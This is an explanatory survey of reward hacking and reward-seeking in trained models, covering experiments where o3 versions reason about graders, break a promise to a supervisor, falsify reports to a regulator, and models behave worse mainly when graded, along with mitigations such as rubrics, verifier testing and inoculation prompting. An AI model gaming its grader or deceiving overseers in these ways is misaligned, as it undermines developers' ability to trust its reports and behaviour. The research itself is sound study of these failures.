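A trait that never appears can't become more common, however useful it would be. This is the mathematical version of Turner's point that reward can't strengthen thoughts the agent doesn't have. His conclusion might fail if a model sometimes thinks about reward and does better when it does, because training will then make it think about reward more often.

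### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is a trained agent's tendency to work out what will be rewarded and aim for it. *Physics of RL*, a post with a toy mathematical model, suggests that this tendency becomes more likely as training becomes more diverse.

In each training environment, a model can either use a habit that works only there or work out what will be rewarded and do that. Both always succeed. Each local habit starts with 100 times the weight of reward-seeking, and each training step in an environment doubles the weights of that environment's habit and of reward-seeking. The model trains for ten steps in total.

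| Environments | Steps in each | Weight of the local habit | Weight of reward-seeking | Share of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 102,400 | 1,024 | 1% |
| 2 | 5 | 3,200 | 1,024 | 24% |
| 5 | 2 | 400 | 1,024 | 72% |
| 10 | 1 | 200 | 1,024 | 84% |

Every training step strengthens reward-seeking, whatever the environment, while each local habit gets stronger only in its own environment. In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can likewise become dominant from a very low starting probability if the training is diverse enough. The boundary between the cases where it does and does not become dominant is close to a straight line when starting probability and training diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales.

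A comment on *Physics of RL* points out the main assumption, that a lesson learned in one environment carries over to the others. Without this transfer, the share of reward-seeking would stay at 1% in every row of the table. The comment adds that reward-seeking might also improve faster than other strategies, because a model that reasons about reward may be more likely to try effective ways of getting it.

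Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about how traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to help researchers compare and test them with numbers.

The argument from variety doesn't single out reward-seeking, however. A model that always tried to do what the user wanted would also have a strategy that works everywhere, and would gain just as much from variety. The difference comes from environments where the reward is wrong, which matter even if they are rare. Suppose the two strategies start with equal weight, and each step that rewards a strategy doubles its weight. If one of ten environments rewards something the user didn't want, the helpful strategy gains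 weight in only nine steps, and reward-seeking ends up with twice its weight.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training favours as strongly as possible, and says these motives are far from certain to arise.

### Models that reason about their graders

Thoughts about reward already occur in language models, so training can strengthen them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from several developers. A grader here is any automated process that scores a model's output, including a verifier. Two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during training and before any safety training, reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts on tests designed to reveal this. Their final action was aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts.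 In one hand-picked case, a user asked for an odd number, but the model could see a note indicating that the grader rewarded even numbers, and it gave an even one.

A model's reasoning about its grader doesn't always appear in what it writes. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes (single attempts at a task), even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, this unspoken reasoning increased during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation influenced what the model did.

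These observations weaken Turner's case as it applies to language models. He assumed that an agent would mostly think about its task and have no particular reason to think about reward. A pretrained language model has read a great deal about how AI systems are trained, so it may think about reward from the start.

### Measuring whose preferences a model follows

A model that does what its grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its users want whenever the grader is right. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI told the two apart by changing what the models believed.

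For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treated it as true. They then trained one copy of a model on documents implying, for instance, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. A second copy received documents that implied the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't simply imitate them. The measure was the difference in behaviour between the two copies:

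gap = logit(share of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − logit(share of double quotes when users prefer them)

Here logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, a shift from 90% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 59%. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader.

The experiment needed two opposing preferences because the researchers had found that the results were ambiguous when they told a model about only one. If a model learns that the grader likes a style, it may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. In an early test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a style of code, and concluded that the leadership must also endorse it.

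The researchers checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On the other three tests, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which had initially leaned that way.

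They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from successive stages of a single training run. They trained 36 copies of each version, covering three matters of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest version to the latest in all three pairings with the grader. The gap changed comparatively little in the other pairings, which makes it less likely that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

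Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
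| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents. So the documents about a grader that rewards finishing didn't make it dishonest, while those about a grader that rewards honesty made it much more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator to avoid a bad outcome, showed the same pattern.

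This is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, and it counts against expecting thoughts about reward to stay marginal. It doesn't rule out a narrower version of Turner's claim. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval in itself or seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its values. Their method can't distinguish the two, and Turner's essay is mainly about the first.

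The evidence also comes from a single training run of a large company's model, and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could simply mean that the model didn't adopt the new beliefs.

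### When cheating spreads

A model can learn a particular trick, such as skipping a difficult test, without caring about reward in general. To test whether reward hacking goes together with reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues studied two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks that could be passed by altering the tests. The documents never mentioned altering tests. On one matter of coding style, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already judged that gpt-oss-120b had taken up reward hacking more strongly.

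In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved worse in settings unrelated to coding. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a model to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task.

The Anthropic researchers largely stopped the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but it no longer had reason to think its trainers didn't want it to. This suggests that the damage comes less from the cheating itself than from what cheating implies about the model's relationship to its instructions. In the warehouse example, a robot that registers payments without deliveries because its designer asked it to test the system learns a different lesson from one that does so secretly. The protection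 is incomplete, and Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and others in which models trained this way could still generalise badly.

In August 2026, Qi and other researchers at Anthropic found a different pattern in the large model described in the previous section, which they had deliberately trained on flawed tasks. The model misbehaved mainly when it believed it was being graded. This fits an agent that pursues recorded reward better than one that has become generally malicious. The result doesn't show how common such agents are when developers take their usual precautions.

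Højmark and colleagues argue that this finding is worrying, even though most real use involves no grader. A model that pursues the grader's approval has nothing to guide it when no grader is present, so its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will act elsewhere. Ordinary training may not remove the tendency. If an agent goes to a coin's usual location instead of to the coin, trainers can move the coin so that the agent loses reward. But a model that correctly predicts what each new grader will reward loses no reward, however varied the tasks become.

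## Ways to narrow the gap

Researchers have tried to narrow the gap at almost every stage, from writing the reward to using the trained agent. Some methods change how the agent interprets a reward, and others limit what it can do to earn one. A designer can also write a more detailed reward, test it before training, or accept that some reward hacking will happen and try to make it less dangerous.

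### Reading the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, whereas most training methods treat it as the definition of the task. A designer picks a reward because it works in the situations they have in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want only in those situations.

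The agent starts with a range of possible true rewards. Each is a list of weights w, one for every feature that might matter, such as squares of grass crossed or parcels stored. The agent works out how it would behave under the written reward in the designer's original environment, and counts how often each feature would come up. If φ stands for those counts, the probability of a list of weights is

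P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the probability of the weights before the agent sees the reward, and w·φ is the true return of the agent's behaviour if those weights are right. The number β is larger for a designer who is better at writing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, so that weights don't become more probable just because they give every behaviour a high return.

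Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a robot crossing a grid to a target. The designer wanted it to arrive quickly and keep off the grass, and the training map had only dirt, grass and the target. Lava covered 5% of the test map. In the harder versions of the test, the written reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot had no lava detector and saw each square as a list of 50 numbers.

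A robot that took the reward literally could drive through the lava, because the reward gave those squares an arbitrary value. The other robot drew a sample of plausible reward weights and chose the route that did best under the worst of them, and it entered the lava much less often. Planning for the worst case is essential here, because a robot that maximised its expected reward over all the plausible weights would behave as if the average weights were certain. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, since it could mistake lava for the target.

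Suppose the warehouse robot moves to a second building that its designer never saw. The indoor near bay is now two steps from the dock, so a round trip takes 6 steps. An open yard, which the robot's software lists as a bay, is one step away. The written reward gives 1 for a parcel in any bay, so a robot that takes this reward literally leaves 210 parcels a shift out in the rain.

The first building had no yard, so there were no yard deliveries to count, and the formula leaves every weight for the yard as probable as before. If −1, 1 and 3 were equally likely, their average would be 1, and a robot that used it would still choose the yard. A robot that plans for the lowest weight, −1, takes its parcels indoors. It would also avoid a new cold room next to the dock, for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest that the robot could ask the designer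 about unfamiliar things.

Inverse reward design also assumes that the written reward works well in the original environment. With b = 1, the robot in the first building leaves 42 perishable parcels in the warm bay each shift. The method would treat this as evidence that the designer doesn't mind perishable parcels being left there.

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a further limit that arises when the designer is wrong about the environment. In their example, the designer has confused a switch that leads to a safe state with one that leads to an unsafe state. Any reward that looks right to the designer sends the agent to the unsafe state, so no single true reward fits both the designer's picture and the real environment. They suggest working out which states the designer expects the agent to reach or avoid, then asking questions to confirm those expectations.

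### A separate reward for each environment

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, use the same idea to make rewards easier to write. The designer normally has to find one reward that works in every training environment, and fixing it for one often breaks it for another. In their method, the designer writes a different reward for each environment and the robot combines them:

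P(w | all the rewards) ∝ P(w) × P(reward 1 | w, environment 1) × … × P(reward n | w, environment n)

Suppose one warehouse handles only perishable parcels and another only ordinary ones. The designer sets b = 3 in the first, where the robot makes 70 far trips, and b = 0 in the second, where it makes 210 near trips. No single value of b gives both results. From the two rewards, the robot can infer that a perishable parcel is worth more than three times as much in the far bay as in the near bay, and an ordinary parcel less than three times as much. If both kinds are worth the same in the near bay, the designer's plan is then the best policy in a mixed warehouse, as long as the robot takes parcels in the order they arrive.

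Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people who set rewards for a robot on a grid and 60 who set them for a robot arm moving around a person and a vase. Everyone tried both methods, adjusting sliders until the robot followed a path they had been shown. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and the robot's regret in new environments (its shortfall from the best possible true return) was 69.8% lower. Participants also rated the method much easier to use.

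In further tests, the advantage of separate rewards depended on how many types of terrain each map contained and how many maps there were. With five relevant types of terrain, separate rewards did better when each map contained three or four of them, but the two methods were about equal when each map contained two or all five. Separate rewards saved a significant amount of time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. The researchers also showed people the right path instead of asking them to think of it, so the studies left out a hard part of real design.

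### Penalising known exploits

A designer can also keep a flawed reward and penalise particular ways of earning it. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) gives a robot 40 steps in a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The robot can carry the dirt to a bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug.

The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, and the proxy total is the rise in this count over a run. The true reward is 1 for each load that reaches the bin. Osei added a cost of 1 each time the robot covers dirt and a cost of 1 if it is still carrying dirt at the end. The three totals then satisfy an exact identity:

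proxy total = true total + cost total

Covering a dirty square, or picking up dirt and never delivering it, adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the cost. Picking up dirt and delivering it adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the true total. Since the robot carries only one load at a time, no dirt counts twice.

The sensor could barely distinguish between two scripted robots that behaved very differently. Over 20 layouts, one that covered dirt ended with an average reading of 24.0 and delivered nothing, while one that always used the bin ended with 23.9 and delivered 3.6 loads. Osei then trained one agent on the proxy alone and another with a penalty of 2 for each unit of cost.

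| Agent | Proxy total | True total | Cost total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Proxy with penalty | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The second agent never covered dirt, and it delivered two of the four loads. Osei describes it as free of both exploits, but a cost of 1 with nothing covered means it ended the run still holding a load.

The second agent's improvement may not be due to the penalty alone. It trained for 800 runs instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the software gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true performance fell back towards that of the first agent. Both agents were also trained and tested on a single layout.

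Osei had to know the exploits in advance to write the cost. Subtracting the cost from the proxy gives exactly the true total, so writing the cost required as much knowledge as writing the true reward. If a designer could enforce a hard limit of K on the cost, the true total would always be at least the proxy total minus K. Osei derived this guarantee but did not train an agent under such a limit.

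Penalising one exploit can also lead the agent to another. Suppose the warehouse designer keeps b = 1 and forbids the robot to set perishable parcels down in the near bay. The robot can still make 210 near trips with ordinary parcels and leave the fish on the dock. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue more generally in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights.

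### Staying close to a trusted policy

In Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's method, the designer chooses a base policy that already behaves acceptably, such as ordinary human driving, and limits how far training can move the agent away from it. The designer doesn't need a list of exploits.

They define a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. The correlation breaks down when a car stops on the ramp, as in the experiments by Pan and colleagues, but ordinary drivers almost never do this. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a lower true return than the base policy.

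Let r be the correlation, and measure the gains in proxy and true return relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The χ² divergence measures how much the new policy's visit counts differ from the base policy's. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 1.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. With a divergence of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the agent might do worse than the base policy. The method therefore trains the agent on the proxy return minus a penalty that grows with the divergence.

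The usual penalty for language models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend using a different divergence and comparing visit counts instead of action probabilities. Small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

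The χ² divergence also grows much faster than the KL divergence when an agent does something that is rare under the base policy. Suppose a driver spends 1% of the time parked on a ramp under the base policy and half the time there under the new one. The χ² divergence is then about 24 and the KL divergence about 1.6. If the driver spent only 0.1% of the time there under the base policy, the two would be about 249 and 2.8.

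The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Both limited versions use the χ² penalty. In the chatbot test, a large learned reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. In the tomato test, a robot can stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

| Test | Base policy | Proxy, no limit | Limit on actions | Limit on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
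|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as limit on actions | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Limiting the visit counts beat the base policy in all four tests where it differed from limiting the actions. But these results use the penalty strength that worked best in each test, and finding that strength required the true reward. The strength recommended in theory depends on r, which a designer also can't measure exactly without the true reward.

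The theorem also does not guarantee that the penalised agent will improve unless the right-hand side of the inequality is positive. Like the early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, the method can give up reward. In the pandemic test, the penalised agent earned far less reward than the one trained on the true reward, probably because good policies there differ a lot from the base policy.

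### Rewards learned from comparisons

Instead of writing a formula, a designer can ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. A common form of this, used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B, people should choose A about 73% of the time. Training then rewards the language model for high-scoring answers.

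Such a reward can reflect things that people recognise but can't easily put into rules. But it is most reliable for answers like those that people compared, and optimisation leads the model away from them. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed that as a language model trains harder against an imperfect reward model, its quality, as measured by a better reward model, rises at first and then falls. The chatbot row above shows the same effect, since optimising the small reward model without a limit left the chatbot much worse than it was at the start. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could hack the larger reward model too, so they didn't train a chatbot directly on it.

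### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria written for a particular question, such as "advises seeing a doctor within 24 hours". A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets. Developers use rubrics for medical advice, research questions and other tasks that have no answer key. A designer can read each criterion and see why an answer scored well, which is difficult with a reward model.

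Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the extra detail prevents hacking. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. Three leading models of the time checked the same answers against the same rubrics. The main measure was the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three models rejected.

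With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The judges mostly made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the one the criterion required.

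A better judge did not solve the problem in the rubrics themselves. In the medical run with the strong judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, while similar evaluators without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

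About 90% of the rubric weight was for things an answer should include, and less than 9% for things it should avoid or get right. Rubric writers can list useful facts more easily than all the ways an answer can mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that their evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the evaluators were language models.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) suggests that adding up the rubric criteria causes much of the damage. It reports that a medical model trained this way raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care in a long answer.

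The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Mentioning a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rephrasing an answer changed it.

One remedy is to group the criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, six about urgent care and four about general advice. One answer meets everything except "call an ambulance", and another meets all six urgent criteria but only one of the others. Adding up the criteria gives the first answer 0.9 and the second 0.7. Grouping them gives the first 0.4 and the second 0.6.

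Each group also has a rule that cancels its credit for a specific failure, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained this way scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria and met more of the rubric than the model trained by adding up scores, which scored 26.0. However, its score was well below the untrained model's 54.1, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes to cautious answers that omit most of what the rubrics require. Credit in one group can also make up for failure in another.

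Another method makes the rubric harder to exploit by changing it during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. All answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable. The model then can't rely on any one criterion being rewarded every time.

The effect of dropping criteria was measured with a stronger judge that was not used in training. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model's score from this judge on science questions peaked near step 200 and had fallen by 21.5 points by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising. With half of the criteria removed, the stronger judge's score still fell, but by 16.4 points. Dropout helped less on medical questions, improving the score by about 2 points late in training.

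Comparing the judges is informative even though the stronger one also makes mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's bias and random noise, and hacking as growth in the bias. A constant bias would shift all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it couldn't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training, which developers could combine with dropout.

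### Testing a verifier before training

A designer can look for holes in a verifier without training a model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, which tests software on large numbers of unusual inputs. The tester generates deliberately wrong answers, gives them to the verifier and to a stricter version of it, and examines every answer that the original accepts and the stricter version rejects. The tester then fixes the fault and repeats the test with new answers.

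Ray planted common faults in verifiers for maths, short programs and tool calls, which are the structured requests that a language model sends to other software. The faulty verifiers accepted 83% of wrong maths answers, 56% of wrong programs and 87% of wrong tool calls. The maths verifier took the first number in the answer as the result, and it accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, and then comparing the numbers more strictly reduced the number accepted to zero.

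A random search of Ray's answer templates found a hole in the maths verifier within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. Ray also tested math-verify, a widely available maths checker, and found that it accepted all ten answers that contained the right number in the text but did not give it as the final answer. This is a fault only if the designer wants the verifier to reject such answers.

The tests also need correct answers, since a verifier that rejects everything also rejects every wrong answer. In Ray's test, a standard tool for checking the format of tool calls accepted none of the 80 wrong calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. The study's main weakness is that Ray wrote the faults, the wrong answers and the strict verifiers. The strict verifiers' perfect scores apply only to those answers. Ray also didn't train a language model against any of the verifiers.

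*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and gives reasons to keep testing the verifier during training. A model's answers change as it learns, so a verifier that handles early answers well may fail on later ones. In one study, a language model that checked answers without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. Some judges also approve an answer consisting of a single colon.

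A verifier that is more accurate in tests doesn't necessarily help much in training. One was far more accurate than math-verify but raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points. But repairing specific faults can work well and cheaply. In one case, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 hackable coding tasks for $3.60.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. They found only seven studies that tested, during training, defences against wrong answers a model could learn to exploit, and each covered one task or a few models. None of the methods they reviewed had been shown to handle random errors, exploitable errors and other systematic errors at once.

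### Comparing a reward with human rankings

To check a reward that scores behaviour directly, a designer can use the agreement score from Muslimani and colleagues, which compares the reward's ranking of example runs with a person's ranking. This takes more effort than the quick checks for driving rewards, but it covers more kinds of behaviour.

Whether a reward function agrees with the correct ranking of an agent's runs can depend on which runs are compared. In their student research poster *Evaluating the Alignment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Khandoker, Muslimani and Taylor tested rewards that people had written for the Hungry-Thirsty game. They collected 10,000 runs of 200 steps each and sorted them by how long the agent had gone without being hungry. Only 5% of the rewards disagreed with the correct ranking among the best runs, compared with 78% among the worst.

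One reward gave 10 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and −0.5 when it was, and it agreed almost perfectly with the rankings of both sets of runs. Another gave 10 when the agent was thirsty but not hungry, and 0 when it was neither. An agent that had eaten therefore lost reward by drinking, although it needed water before it could eat again. This reward agreed poorly with the ranking of bad runs.

Pan and colleagues found that proxies usually matched the true reward less well for trained agents than for beginners. A designer should therefore include clumsy, ordinary and highly skilled behaviour in the ranking. Highly skilled behaviour is the hardest to provide because the designer may not have thought of the exploit a skilled agent will find.

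### Giving hacking a safer motive

The methods described so far try to prevent or reduce hacking. In 2026, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposed a backup in case they fail. It would give a model a fairly harmless motive that explains its hacking, so that training strengthens this motive instead of a more dangerous one, such as a desire for power. The name refers to the channel that releases floodwater safely from a dam.

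The motive would be a wish to score well on the current task, however the developer says it is scored. Developers would teach it before reinforcement learning, for example by training the model on documents that describe it. If the model then cheated on a test, training would ideally strengthen this wish. Redwood Research sees this method as compatible with inoculation prompting, which works through the training prompt instead.

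After training, developers would tell the model that it will receive the maximum score whatever it does, unless it behaves dangerously. If the model believes this, it gains nothing by cheating, and its behaviour depends on its other motives. Redwood compares the score to a school grade. A student may care about deserving a good grade even if the teacher records the wrong one, so the developer's word could be enough to satisfy the model's desire for a high score.

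The main risk is that the agent may stop doing its task. If the warehouse robot aims only to make payments register, and its designer guarantees full payment in advance, it has no reason to deliver parcels. The guarantee is useful only if the robot also has another aim, such as storing parcels well. Redwood says that the wish for a good score might displace such aims during training, since that wish is enough by itself to earn the highest reward. A model might also associate the skills it learned in training with scoring well, and stop using them once its score is guaranteed.

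Redwood lists other drawbacks. Making scores more prominent could lead a model to hack earlier and more often, and could weaken its reluctance to hack. A model with one clear goal might also plan better than one with a collection of habits, which would make it better at deceiving its developers. A guaranteed score wouldn't change habits that don't depend on wanting a score, such as always ending a program early so that its tests can't fail. Redwood's experiments were still under way when it published the proposal, so it reported no results.
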